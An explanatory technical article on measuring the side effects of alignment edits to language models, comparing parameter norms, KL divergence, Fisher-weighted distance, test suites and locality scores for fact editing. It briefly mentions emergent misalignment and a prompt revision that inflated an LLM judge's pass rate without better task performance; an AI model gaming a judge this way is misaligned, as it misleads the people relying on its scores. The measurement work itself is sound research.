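# Measuring How Much a Model's Behaviour Changed After an Alignment Edit

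## What an alignment edit is and four ways to measure its side effects

An alignment edit is a change to a trained language model meant to alter one behaviour, such as making the model refuse requests for weapon designs or stop giving the wrong capital for a country. The edit usually changes other behaviours too. Training on mathematics problems can make a model worse at everyday reasoning, and training on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly almost everywhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Collateral change is any change in behaviour that the developer did not intend. Researchers measure it in four main ways: how far the weights moved, how far they moved in directions that affect the outputs, how far the output probabilities shifted, and how much the scores on a set of tests changed. Different measures can rank the same two edits in opposite orders.

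### Models and edits

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Write $\pi_\theta(v \mid c)$ for the probability of token $v$ after the text $c$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. To answer a prompt $x$, the software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is therefore a product:

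$$\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\cdot\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

The model's behaviour on a prompt is this distribution over all possible responses. A refusal rate, for example, is the total probability of the responses that count as refusals. An edit replaces the original distribution $\pi_0$ with a new one, $\pi_1$, on every prompt, including prompts that nobody considered.

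Most edits are further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training reinforces the better ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses, the quantities that training pushes down, in matching form:

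$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\beta}[\log \pi(y \mid x)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi_\beta$ is the outside source of the example answers, and $A$, the advantage, is an answer's score relative to other answers to the same prompt. The important difference is in the subscripts, which show where the answers come from. SFT pulls the model towards outside text that it may almost never have written itself, while RL reweights text that it already produces.

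The score in RL can come from a second model trained on human preferences (RL from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximises $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where $r$ is the reward and KL is a divergence defined below. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the ideal solution: $\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the odds of an answer with reward 1 against an answer with reward 0 by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The formula applies to each training prompt separately and doesn't constrain behaviour on other prompts, which depends on how the network generalises.

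Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces how many numbers either kind of training has to adjust. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it to give $W + BA$. At rank 128, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 1 million trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used that rank to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on mathematics. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 65.8%, while accuracy on three commonsense benchmarks fell from 59.1% to 43.8%. Training the same model on code instead raised its commonsense accuracy to 64.7%. So collateral change can be an improvement, and it can be large even when few numbers are trained.

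Some edits involve no ordinary training. In a direct weight edit, a developer calculates a change to a few chosen matrices, typically to replace one fact with another. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the model's activations, the internal vectors it computes while processing text. A developer can also rewrite the standing instructions that come before every user's message. For such prompts, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes a constraint on the artefact, such as a limit on the number of words changed, from a constraint on behaviour, such as a limit on how far the output distribution may shift. One new line can change the responses far more than a long addition does. The same distinction applies to edits to the weights.

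### Describing a change and predicting one

Suppose a laboratory runs 500 prompts through a model before and after an edit, and refusals fall from 97% to 95%. Apart from sampling noise, there is little to dispute about this figure as a description of those prompts. But the laboratory usually wants to know how the model will respond to next month's users, who will send other prompts. Using the figure to predict that requires some reason to think the untested prompts resemble the tested ones. For example, the 500 may have been drawn at random from real traffic, or the same measure may have predicted side effects well in earlier experiments.

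Parameter distance can be computed without prompts. Fisher-weighted distance and KL divergence have to be measured on chosen inputs, so their results depend on both the inputs and the formula. Shenfeld and colleagues, for instance, computed KL on prompts from the new task they were training and the Fisher matrix on inputs from the previous task, so their figures for the two measures differ in inputs as well as in definition.

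### Parameter distance

Let $\Delta\theta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$ be the list of changes to the weights. Three norms are in common use:

$$\|\Delta\theta\|_1 = \sum_j |\Delta\theta_j|, \qquad \|\Delta\theta\|_2 = \Big(\sum_j \Delta\theta_j^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \|\Delta W\|_{\mathrm{spec}} = \max_{\|h\|_2 = 1} \|\Delta W h\|_2.$$

The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the changes. The L2, or Euclidean, norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a few large changes dominate it. The spectral norm applies to one weight matrix at a time and is the most the edit can change that matrix's output, measured by L2 norm, for an input vector of length one.

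Anyone who has both sets of weights can compute the first two measures in a single pass over the files, but edits of equal length can have very different effects. Doubling the value weights of an attention layer and halving its output weights changes many parameters by a large amount but leaves every output of the model unchanged, while a tiny change in a sensitive direction may alter the outputs a lot. Length would be informative if training picked directions at random, which it does not. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected effect of an update of length $\eta$ in a random direction among $n$ weights depends only on $\eta$ and the average sensitivity of all the directions.

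For steering and prompt changes, $\Delta\theta$ is zero however much the behaviour changes. For steering, the size of the added vector can be measured instead. If the vector $u$ is added just before the output matrix $W$, it shifts the model's raw token scores by the same amount, $Wu$, on every input, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves that the KL divergence per token is then at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\|Wu\|_2^2$. This limit also holds on untested inputs, which is rare. It does not cover a vector added in an earlier layer, because the rest of the network can amplify that vector by different amounts on different texts.

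### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the output probabilities themselves. For one position in a text, with $c$ the text so far, the forward KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_1) = \sum_v \pi_0(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(v \mid c)}{\pi_1(v \mid c)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Reverse KL swaps the two models, so it averages over the edited model's outputs.

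The two directions can give very different values. If the original model gave a harmful response once in a million times and the edited model gives it 5% of the time, then ignoring all other differences, forward KL is 0.05 nats and reverse KL is 0.49. Reverse KL is larger because only the edited model's samples contain the new behaviour often enough to affect the result much. For a good behaviour that drops from 5% to one in a million, the two values are swapped. Forward KL is thus more sensitive to what the model has lost, and reverse KL to what it has gained. Papers do not agree on the names. Wahi uses "forward KL" for the divergence with the changed model first, and Lambert uses it for one with the training target first. Here forward always means that the original model comes first.

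For a whole response, the sum runs over every possible string of tokens instead of every possible token. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states a chain rule by which the KL of a response is the expected sum of the per-token KLs along responses drawn from the first-named model. Small per-token values therefore add up. The running example in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a response of 4,096 tokens with a KL of at most 0.0001 nats at each one. The KL of the whole response can then reach 0.41 nats, which is no longer negligible. A reported KL is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

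Nobody can sum over all strings, so researchers estimate the KL from samples. The simplest method draws responses from $\pi_0$ and averages $\log(\pi_0(y \mid x)/\pi_1(y \mid x))$. This estimate is right on average but noisy. If an edit moves a yes-or-no token from 50% "yes" to 60%, the true forward KL is 0.020 nats, but each draw gives either −0.18 or +0.22. An unlucky run of draws can therefore give a negative estimate, although KL is never negative. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) recommend computing the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response, then adding these up. In the yes-or-no example, this gives 0.020 from a single draw. They prove that this estimator is also right on average and never has higher variance than the simple one. It needs no extra computation, because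 the models have already produced both distributions. When they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning to write positive film reviews, it gave the steadiest estimates of all the methods they tested. A popular alternative, proposed by John Schulman in 2020, never gives a negative estimate, but its variance can be unbounded.

Storage can be an obstacle, since 500 responses of 500 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, require 25 billion probabilities per model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) examines smaller records for use during training, including a few extra sampled tokens at each position, or the top $K$ tokens with the rest combined. The sampled tokens give a KL estimate that is correct on average. Combining tokens can lower the KL but never raise it, so a top-$K$ figure may miss a change among rare tokens.

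### Fisher-weighted distance

The Fisher-weighted distance goes back to the weights but counts each direction by how strongly it moves the outputs. For one input, the Fisher information matrix is

$$F_x = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big],$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ lists how much the log-probability of a response changes per unit of change in each weight. Averaging $F_x$ over the measurement inputs gives $F$, and the measure is $\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$ or its square root. Springer and colleagues average over prompts that exercise a particular safety behaviour, so that $F$ describes the sensitivity of that behaviour. Averaging over the fine-tuning prompts would give another matrix and possibly another answer.

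For small edits this distance is KL divergence in another form. Fix an input and let $g(\delta) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta+\delta})$.

- At $\delta = 0$ the two distributions coincide, so $g(0) = 0$.
- The gradient there is $-\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)] = -\sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = -\nabla 1 = 0$, because the probabilities always add up to one.
- The matrix of second derivatives is $-\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \log \pi_\theta(y)]$. Now $\nabla^2 \log \pi = \nabla^2\pi/\pi - (\nabla\log\pi)(\nabla\log\pi)^\top$, and the first term again averages to zero. What remains, with the sign reversed, is $F_x$.

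A second-order Taylor expansion then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta+\Delta\theta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

Pang and colleagues list the conditions under which the formula holds, mainly that the probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and that no response goes from possible to impossible or the reverse. The error shrinks faster than the square of the edit's length. Reverse KL has the same second-order term, so the choice between forward and reverse KL matters only for larger edits. The formula keeps the same form when averaged over inputs. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out that this average can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, since the outputs come from the model itself.

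The full matrix is out of reach for a large model: seven billion weights would need about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Many researchers keep only the diagonal, which is the average squared gradient of each weight:

$$\hat{F}_{jj} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2.$$

Taking the $y_i$ from a dataset instead of from the model adds a second approximation to this formula, and the result is known as the empirical Fisher. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) gives the usual reason for using it, which is that the true matrix takes several backward passes per input. Dropping the off-diagonal entries also ignores how weights act together. If two weights add into the same score, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the score unchanged, but the diagonal formula still counts both changes.

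Once an edit exists, $\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$ can be computed without building or storing $F$, because by the definition of $F$ it equals the average of $(\Delta\theta^\top \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x))^2$. This takes one gradient and one dot product per sampled response. But someone who has both models can usually compute the KL directly, without assuming that the change is small. The matrix is more useful before an edit, when $\Delta\theta$ does not yet exist and a developer wants to know which directions to avoid.

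### Two updates of the same length

A model with two weights shows how much these measures can differ. It refuses an input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ with probability $\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. It starts at $w = (0,0)$, so it refuses every input with probability $0.5$. The only measurement input is $(1,0)$. For a logistic model, the Fisher matrix on one input is $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, where $p$ is the refusal probability. Here its only nonzero entry is $0.25$, for the first weight.

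| | Update $(0.4, 0)$ | Update $(0, 0.4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 and spectral norm | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$ on $(1,0)$ | 0.0200 | 0 |
| Forward KL on $(1,0)$, in nats | 0.0199 | 0 |
| Refusal probability on $(1,0)$ | 50% → 59.9% | 50% → 50% |
| Refusal probability on $(0,10)$ | 50% → 50% | 50% → 98.2% |

Each of the three norms is the same for both updates. On the measurement input, the Fisher approximation is very accurate, and both it and the KL correctly show that the update $(0, 0.4)$ had no effect. On the untested input $(0,10)$, the same update raises the probability of refusal from one half to nearly 1. Using either the Fisher approximation or the KL to predict the change on $(0,10)$ therefore ranks the two updates in the wrong order.

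Adding $(0,10)$ to the measurement inputs corrects the ranking of the two updates. The average forward KL becomes 0.010 nats for the update $(0.4, 0)$ and 0.66 nats for $(0, 0.4)$. The Fisher formula gives 0.010 and 1.0, so it now ranks the updates correctly but overstates the larger value by about half. The quadratic approximation is accurate only on inputs where the edit's effect is small, and the same edit can have a small effect on one input and a large effect on another.

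### Behavioural test suites

A behavioural test suite is a fixed set of prompts with a rule or a judge that scores the responses. If $f_x(y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, between 0 and 1, the measure is the change in the average:

$$\Delta S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_1} f_x(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0} f_x(y)\big].$$

A suite counts only the changes its author chose to include. The other measures count every change in the output probabilities or the weights, even if the model has only started to write "cannot" instead of "can't".

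Lambert describes two ways of scoring questions with known answers. Exact match compares the generated answer with the right one. Log-likelihood scoring checks whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, which removes the randomness of sampling but requires access to the probabilities. Under exact match, a model that knows the answer but writes it in an unexpected format scores zero. Lambert warns that prompt formatting alone can lower a score from 60% to nearly zero. A lower score after an edit may therefore mean that the model lost knowledge, or only that it now formats its answers differently.

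Another language model, called an LLM judge, often scores open-ended responses by grading them against written instructions. Judges are far cheaper than people but have weaknesses. For example, Wahi reports a prompt revision that raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had picked up words that the judge tended to grade highly, but the system was no more precise at its actual task of finding defects.

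The result also depends on how you average the changes. If an edit raises one benchmark by ten points and lowers another by ten, the plain average is zero. *TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a forgetting score that counts only the losses, $\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} \min(\Delta S_b, 0)$ over $B$ benchmarks, which would be −5 here. Chance variation also limits how small a change these measures can detect. On 500 prompts with a score near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points for each model.

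| Measure | Access | Inputs | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter distance | Both sets of weights | None | One subtraction per weight |
| Fisher-weighted distance | Both sets of weights, gradients of the original model | Measurement inputs, no labels | A forward and a backward pass per sampled response |
| KL divergence | Next-token probabilities of both models | Measurement inputs, no labels | Responses from one model, a forward pass of each over them |
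| Behavioural test suite | Responses only | Test prompts with a rule or judge | Responses from both models, then scoring |

A customer who reaches a model only through a chat window can run a test suite and nothing else in the table.

### How much a score can move

KL divergence and test scores have a firm mathematical connection, Pinsker's inequality. On a given input, a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most

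$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1} f_x - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} f_x\big| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

To prove the limit for a pass-or-fail score, let $p$ be the pass probability before the edit and $q$ the pass probability after it, and consider $h(q) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - 2(p-q)^2$. This is zero at $q = p$, and its derivative is $(q-p)\big(\tfrac{1}{q(1-q)} - 4\big)$. Since $q(1-q)$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{4}$, the second factor is never negative. So $h$ falls until $q$ reaches $p$ and rises afterwards, which means its minimum is zero. Reducing a full response to pass or fail cannot raise the KL, so the limit also holds with the KL of the full response. The proof extends to graded scores by treating the grade as the chance of a pass.

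Pinsker's inequality holds for KL in either direction, and the smaller value gives the tighter limit. In the two-weight model, the update $(0.4, 0)$ has a KL of 0.0199 on the measurement input, which limits the change to 10.0 percentage points. The actual change was 9.9. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 1 and is useless. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality is better there, and it limits the change to $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's limit is the tighter one up to 1.594 nats.

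An edit with a small KL can still make a harmful answer much more likely when people can try again. Suppose an edit raises the chance of a harmful answer to one prompt from practically nothing to 1%. The forward KL is 0.01 nats, so Pinsker's inequality caps the change in probability for a single answer at 7 percentage points. But someone who sends the prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. This is consistent with the inequality, because the 100 answers treated as one long response have a KL of 1 nat, which raises the cap to 71 points.

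The inequality also holds for averages over prompts. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the average change is at most the average of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_x/2}$, which is at most the square root of half the average KL. Both the change and the KL must be averaged over the same prompts. Khan and colleagues state a theorem of this kind for forgetting, with a constant twice as large as necessary, and it uses the KL on the evaluation prompts. But in their experiments they computed KL on prompts from the new training task and compared it with losses on a separate suite, which the theorem does not cover. If KL on one set of prompts predicts scores on another, that is an empirical finding about how networks generalise, and it could fail for the next edit.

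### One prompt in ten thousand

The average KL can hide rare failures even when it is measured on the right population of prompts. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.01 on one prompt in 10,000 and doesn't change the others. On the affected prompt, counting only refusal or compliance, the KL in either direction is $0.98 \ln 99$, about 4.5 nats. The average over all prompts is 0.00045. An edit that lowered the probability of refusal from 0.99 to about 0.987 on every prompt would have the same average, but few people would consider the two edits equally serious.

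Li and colleagues prove, for positions within generated text, that no formula can turn a limit on the average KL into a limit on the maximum. If one context occurs with probability $p$ and has a KL of 1 nat, and the KL is zero everywhere else, then the average goes to zero as $p$ shrinks while the maximum stays at 1 nat.

Random testing has the same weakness. The chance that 500 randomly drawn prompts include an affected one is $1 - 0.9999^{500}$, or about 5%, whether the tester measures KL or refusals. If an affected prompt turns up, the refusal rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, which is well within sampling noise. The KL on that prompt would stand out at 4.5 nats among zeros if the tester checks the largest values and not only the mean. A tester needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of drawing at least one affected prompt, but may need only a handful of prompts with some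 idea of where the edit went wrong.

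## Editing single facts: locality scores, KL divergence and growing weights

When a developer directly edits a model's weights to replace one fact, that answer and its logical consequences should change, and everything else should stay the same. Researchers call the second requirement locality, or specificity, and have scored it since the early 2020s. Several of the usual scores barely change even when the edited model's outputs change a lot.

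### Keys, target values and the preservation term

Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which ends in a matrix $W$. This matrix takes an activation vector $k$, the key, and returns $Wk$, the value, which the layer adds to the model's running representation of the text. On a common interpretation, the key encodes what the text is about and the value encodes the information the model retrieves. Locate-then-edit methods change $W$ so that it returns a new value for one key. The best known are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, and their extension MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), which can edit thousands of facts and spreads the change over several layers.

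In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) explain the procedure using the false statement "The capital of Malaysia is Singapore".

1. Choose where to edit. Experiments on the activations, or a plain search over layers, show which layer matters most for recalling facts. The position is the last token of the subject, "Malaysia", and $k$ is the key at that position.
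2. Leave the weights alone and use gradient descent to find a value vector $m$ that makes the model continue with "Singapore", averaged over several random opening texts.
3. Calculate a change $\Delta$ to the matrix so that $(W+\Delta)k$ comes close to $m$, while the outputs for a large set of background keys stay nearly the same.

For many facts at once, the third step is a least-squares problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write it as

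$$\min_{\Delta}\; \sum_{i} \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j} \|\Delta k_j\|^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the edited facts and $j$ over background keys from a source such as Wikipedia. The second sum is the preservation term. Since $\Delta k_j$ is the change in the matrix's output for key $k_j$, the term penalises any movement on background text, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Put the edited keys, target values and background keys side by side as the columns of $K_I$, $M$ and $K_J$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta(K_IK_I^\top + \lambda K_JK_J^\top) = (M - WK_I)K_I^\top$, and therefore

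$$\Delta = (M - WK_I)\,K_I^\top\,(K_IK_I^\top + \lambda K_JK_J^\top)^{-1}.$$

For a single fact this simplifies. Let $C = K_JK_J^\top$ and let $r = m - Wk$ be the change the edit is meant to make in the value. Then

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{\lambda + k^\top C^{-1}k}, \qquad \Delta k_j = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k_j}{\lambda + k^\top C^{-1}k}\; r.$$

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the first formula becomes ROME's rule, which fits the new fact exactly and disturbs the background as little as an exact fit allows. The second formula shows which background keys the edit also affects. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is zero, a background key with the same length as $k$ and a cosine similarity of 0.5 to it receives half of the edit. The key comes from the last token of the subject, so other questions about Malaysia are likely to produce similar keys and be affected most.

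The preservation term equals $\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top)$, a parameter distance that weights changes in each input direction by how strongly background text activates that direction. A Fisher-weighted distance would also account for how much the model's final output depends on this layer's output.

### Three ways to score locality

Two datasets dominate the field. CounterFact has 21,919 false statements to edit in, each with neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the old answer. If the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, a neighbourhood prompt asks for Montesquieu's, which should still be French. ZsRE consists of questions with short answers and supplies unrelated questions for the locality test. Evaluators score the edited model in three ways:

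- Exact match works as on other benchmarks, so "MIT" fails if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".
- Teacher-forced token match supplies the question together with the correct answer, then counts how many answer tokens the model ranked first given the tokens before them. Once "Massachusetts" is in place, "Institute of Technology" is an easy guess whatever the question was.
- The old-versus-new comparison, or neighbourhood score, passes a prompt if the model finds the old answer more probable than the answer the edit introduced. Montesquieu's mother tongue could drift to Italian and still pass, as long as English did not overtake French.

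All three use the dataset's answer in place of the model's answer before the edit. ZsRE has no false target answers for its unrelated questions, so evaluators use token match instead of the comparison used for CounterFact.

### The 2023 benchmark that added KL divergence

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) describe a side effect they call "loud facts". They used ROME to edit GPT-2-medium, a small early model, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. If a prompt also mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts could not reveal this because they never mention the edited subject.

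Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They also added the forward KL for the next token, which registers more than changes in the old and new answers. Their baseline, FT-L, is ordinary fine-tuning of one layer with a cap on how far any weight may move. These are the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights:

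| | Neighbourhood score, plain prompts | Neighbourhood score, with edit prepended | KL, plain prompts | KL, with edit prepended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 18 × 10⁻⁶ |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.92 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

On the plain prompts, MEMIT is the most local method by both measures, but when one sentence is added to the prompt, FT-L is. KL on the plain prompts would therefore not have predicted the failure any better than the older score did, and the choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of measure. On the longer prompts, the unedited model's neighbourhood score also falls, from 0.83 to 0.63, probably because the false statement has just appeared in the text. KL has an advantage here because it compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, so this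 effect does not count as a difference between them.

The KL values in the table can't be in nats. By Pinsker's inequality, an average KL of 18 × 10⁻⁶ nats would limit the average change in any token's probability to 0.3 percentage points. Yet on the same prompts, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report that ROME changed the average gap between the probabilities of the correct and the new answer from +0.11 to −0.12. The values may have been divided by the vocabulary size, about 50,000 tokens, which would explain the mismatch and put ROME's true figure near 0.9 nats. The ranking of the methods would stay the same.

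### How well the older scores track a known disturbance

Three years later, Liu and colleagues tested the older scores on an unedited model. They put 2,000 ZsRE locality questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and had an LLM judge compare its answers with the dataset's. Only about 33% agreed. Even on those questions, exact match was just 0.5%, because the model phrased its correct answers differently. Token match was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest. Because it differs so little between answers the model knows and answers it doesn't, it is a poor guide to whether an edit has destroyed knowledge. CounterFact did better, with 51% of its answers agreeing with the model's and an exact match of 35.7% on those.

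They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in a single batch and varied $\lambda$ between 150 and 1.5 million, around the usual 15,000. Weaker preservation should disturb the model more, and a good locality score should reflect that. They computed KL at the last token of each question and top-k overlap, which is the share of the original model's $k$ most probable next tokens that are still among the edited model's top $k$. To compare how different measures rank the unedited model and five values of $\lambda$, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

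| Score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dataset | Unedited → weakest preservation | Kendall's τ, without sign | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | CounterFact | 21.3% → 23.0% | 0.20 | Wrong |
| Exact match | ZsRE | 0.2% → 4.8% | 0.73 | Wrong |
| Token match | ZsRE | 38.5% → 42.9% | 0.60 | Wrong |
| Old versus new | CounterFact | 89.3% → 87.1% | 0.87 | Right |
| KL divergence | CounterFact | 0 → 0.552 | 1.00 | Right |
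| KL divergence | ZsRE | 0 → 1.032 | 1.00 | Right |
| Top-1 overlap | CounterFact | 100% → 74.1% | 1.00 | Right |
| Top-1 overlap | ZsRE | 100% → 29.4% | 1.00 | Right |

The overlaps for the top 5 and top 10 tokens also gave a τ of 1.00 on both datasets.

Liu and colleagues report τ without its sign, which hides that the correlations of 0.73 and 0.60 on ZsRE are in the wrong direction. Exact match and token match went up as the edits disturbed the model more. A likely reason is that 2,000 edits with short answers taught the chat model to reply in the dataset's format. Yet the model's most probable next token had changed on 71% of the locality questions.

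The old-versus-new comparison did better, ordering all but one pair of settings correctly, although its score moved by only about two points. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same score fell from 85.8% to 68.5% and had a τ of 1.00, so its lack of sensitivity depends on the model.

### Does the preservation term predict side effects?

A perfect correlation with the preservation term is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment varies only $\lambda$. When a single matrix is solved for fixed targets, raising $\lambda$ can never increase the preservation term, so the reference order is largely known in advance. A measure scores 1.00 if it correctly ranks six versions of the same edit, from no edit to the most disruptive. The result is still some evidence, because the preservation term uses background keys inside a few layers, while KL uses the final output on other prompts. But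 it only shows that the two rise and fall together as $\lambda$ changes.

In the same experiments, the term did not track KL across the two datasets. At the usual $\lambda$ of 15,000, the term's average over the five edited layers of Llama-3-8B was 0.093 for the CounterFact edits and 0.062 for the ZsRE edits. KL on each dataset's locality prompts went the other way, from 0.43 on CounterFact to 0.66 on ZsRE, so the edits with the smaller term shifted the answers more. Liu and colleagues call the term only a reference signal and say that it does not uniquely determine locality. They also compute KL at a single position, which can miss a change later in the answer.

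Comparing different editing methods is a harder test of these scores. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, drops the preservation term and instead restricts the edit to directions in which background keys have little component. On CounterFact, its old-versus-new score is close to MEMIT's (87.2% against 87.7%), but its KL divergence is higher (0.63 against 0.43). Across the unedited model and ten methods, the ranking by top-1 overlap was almost the same on CounterFact and ZsRE (τ = 0.97), and the ranking by KL was fairly stable (τ = 0.75). Among the older scores, exact match had a τ of 0.28. The others had a τ of −0.09, but some disagreement was to be expected because that figure compares old-versus-new on CounterFact with token match on ZsRE.

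A low KL can also mean that the edit failed. WISE, a method that stores edits in a separate memory, had a KL of 0.09 on CounterFact, but only 18% of its edits succeeded.

### Facts that should change along with the edit

Some changes beyond the edited answer are desirable. If a footballer moves to another club, the model's answer about the player's league may have to change too, but its answer about the player's nationality should not. KL divergence on prompts about the player would rise with either change, so someone has to decide in advance which answers should change.

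Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested edits to GPT-J on RippleEdits, a benchmark of related facts. On average across five editing methods, edits changed 63% of the facts that should have changed and disturbed 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. MEMIT alone disturbed 66% of the facts that should have stayed the same, yet it lowered GPT-J's score on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts by only one point. The two tests use different scoring rules, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the choice of facts probably explains much of the gap. CounterFact's prompts are about other people who share the edited person's original answer, while RippleEdits includes other facts about the edited person.

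Huang and colleagues also found more damage when the facts meant to be preserved had keys closer to the edited key, as the formula for $\Delta k_j$ would suggest, and when those facts were densely packed. These are correlations across naturally occurring edits, but they still help in choosing measurement inputs, because a tester can compute the keys before editing and include the facts nearest to the edit.

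### Thousands of edits in sequence

Developers who want to keep a model up to date would have to edit it repeatedly. Whether they apply the edits in one batch or in successive rounds then matters a great deal. In the experiment above, after 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch at the usual $\lambda$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept the same most probable next token on 77% of locality prompts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, applied the same number of MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. General ability, which they measured with the language-understanding benchmark GLUE, was stable at first, deteriorated quickly after round 10, and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20.

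The edited matrices grow over a sequence of edits. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and found that the norm of the edited matrices rose to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and to twice that value with AlphaEdit. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, also from 2025, reports that the norm rose with the number of updates in every method tested, including ordinary fine-tuning of a few layers.

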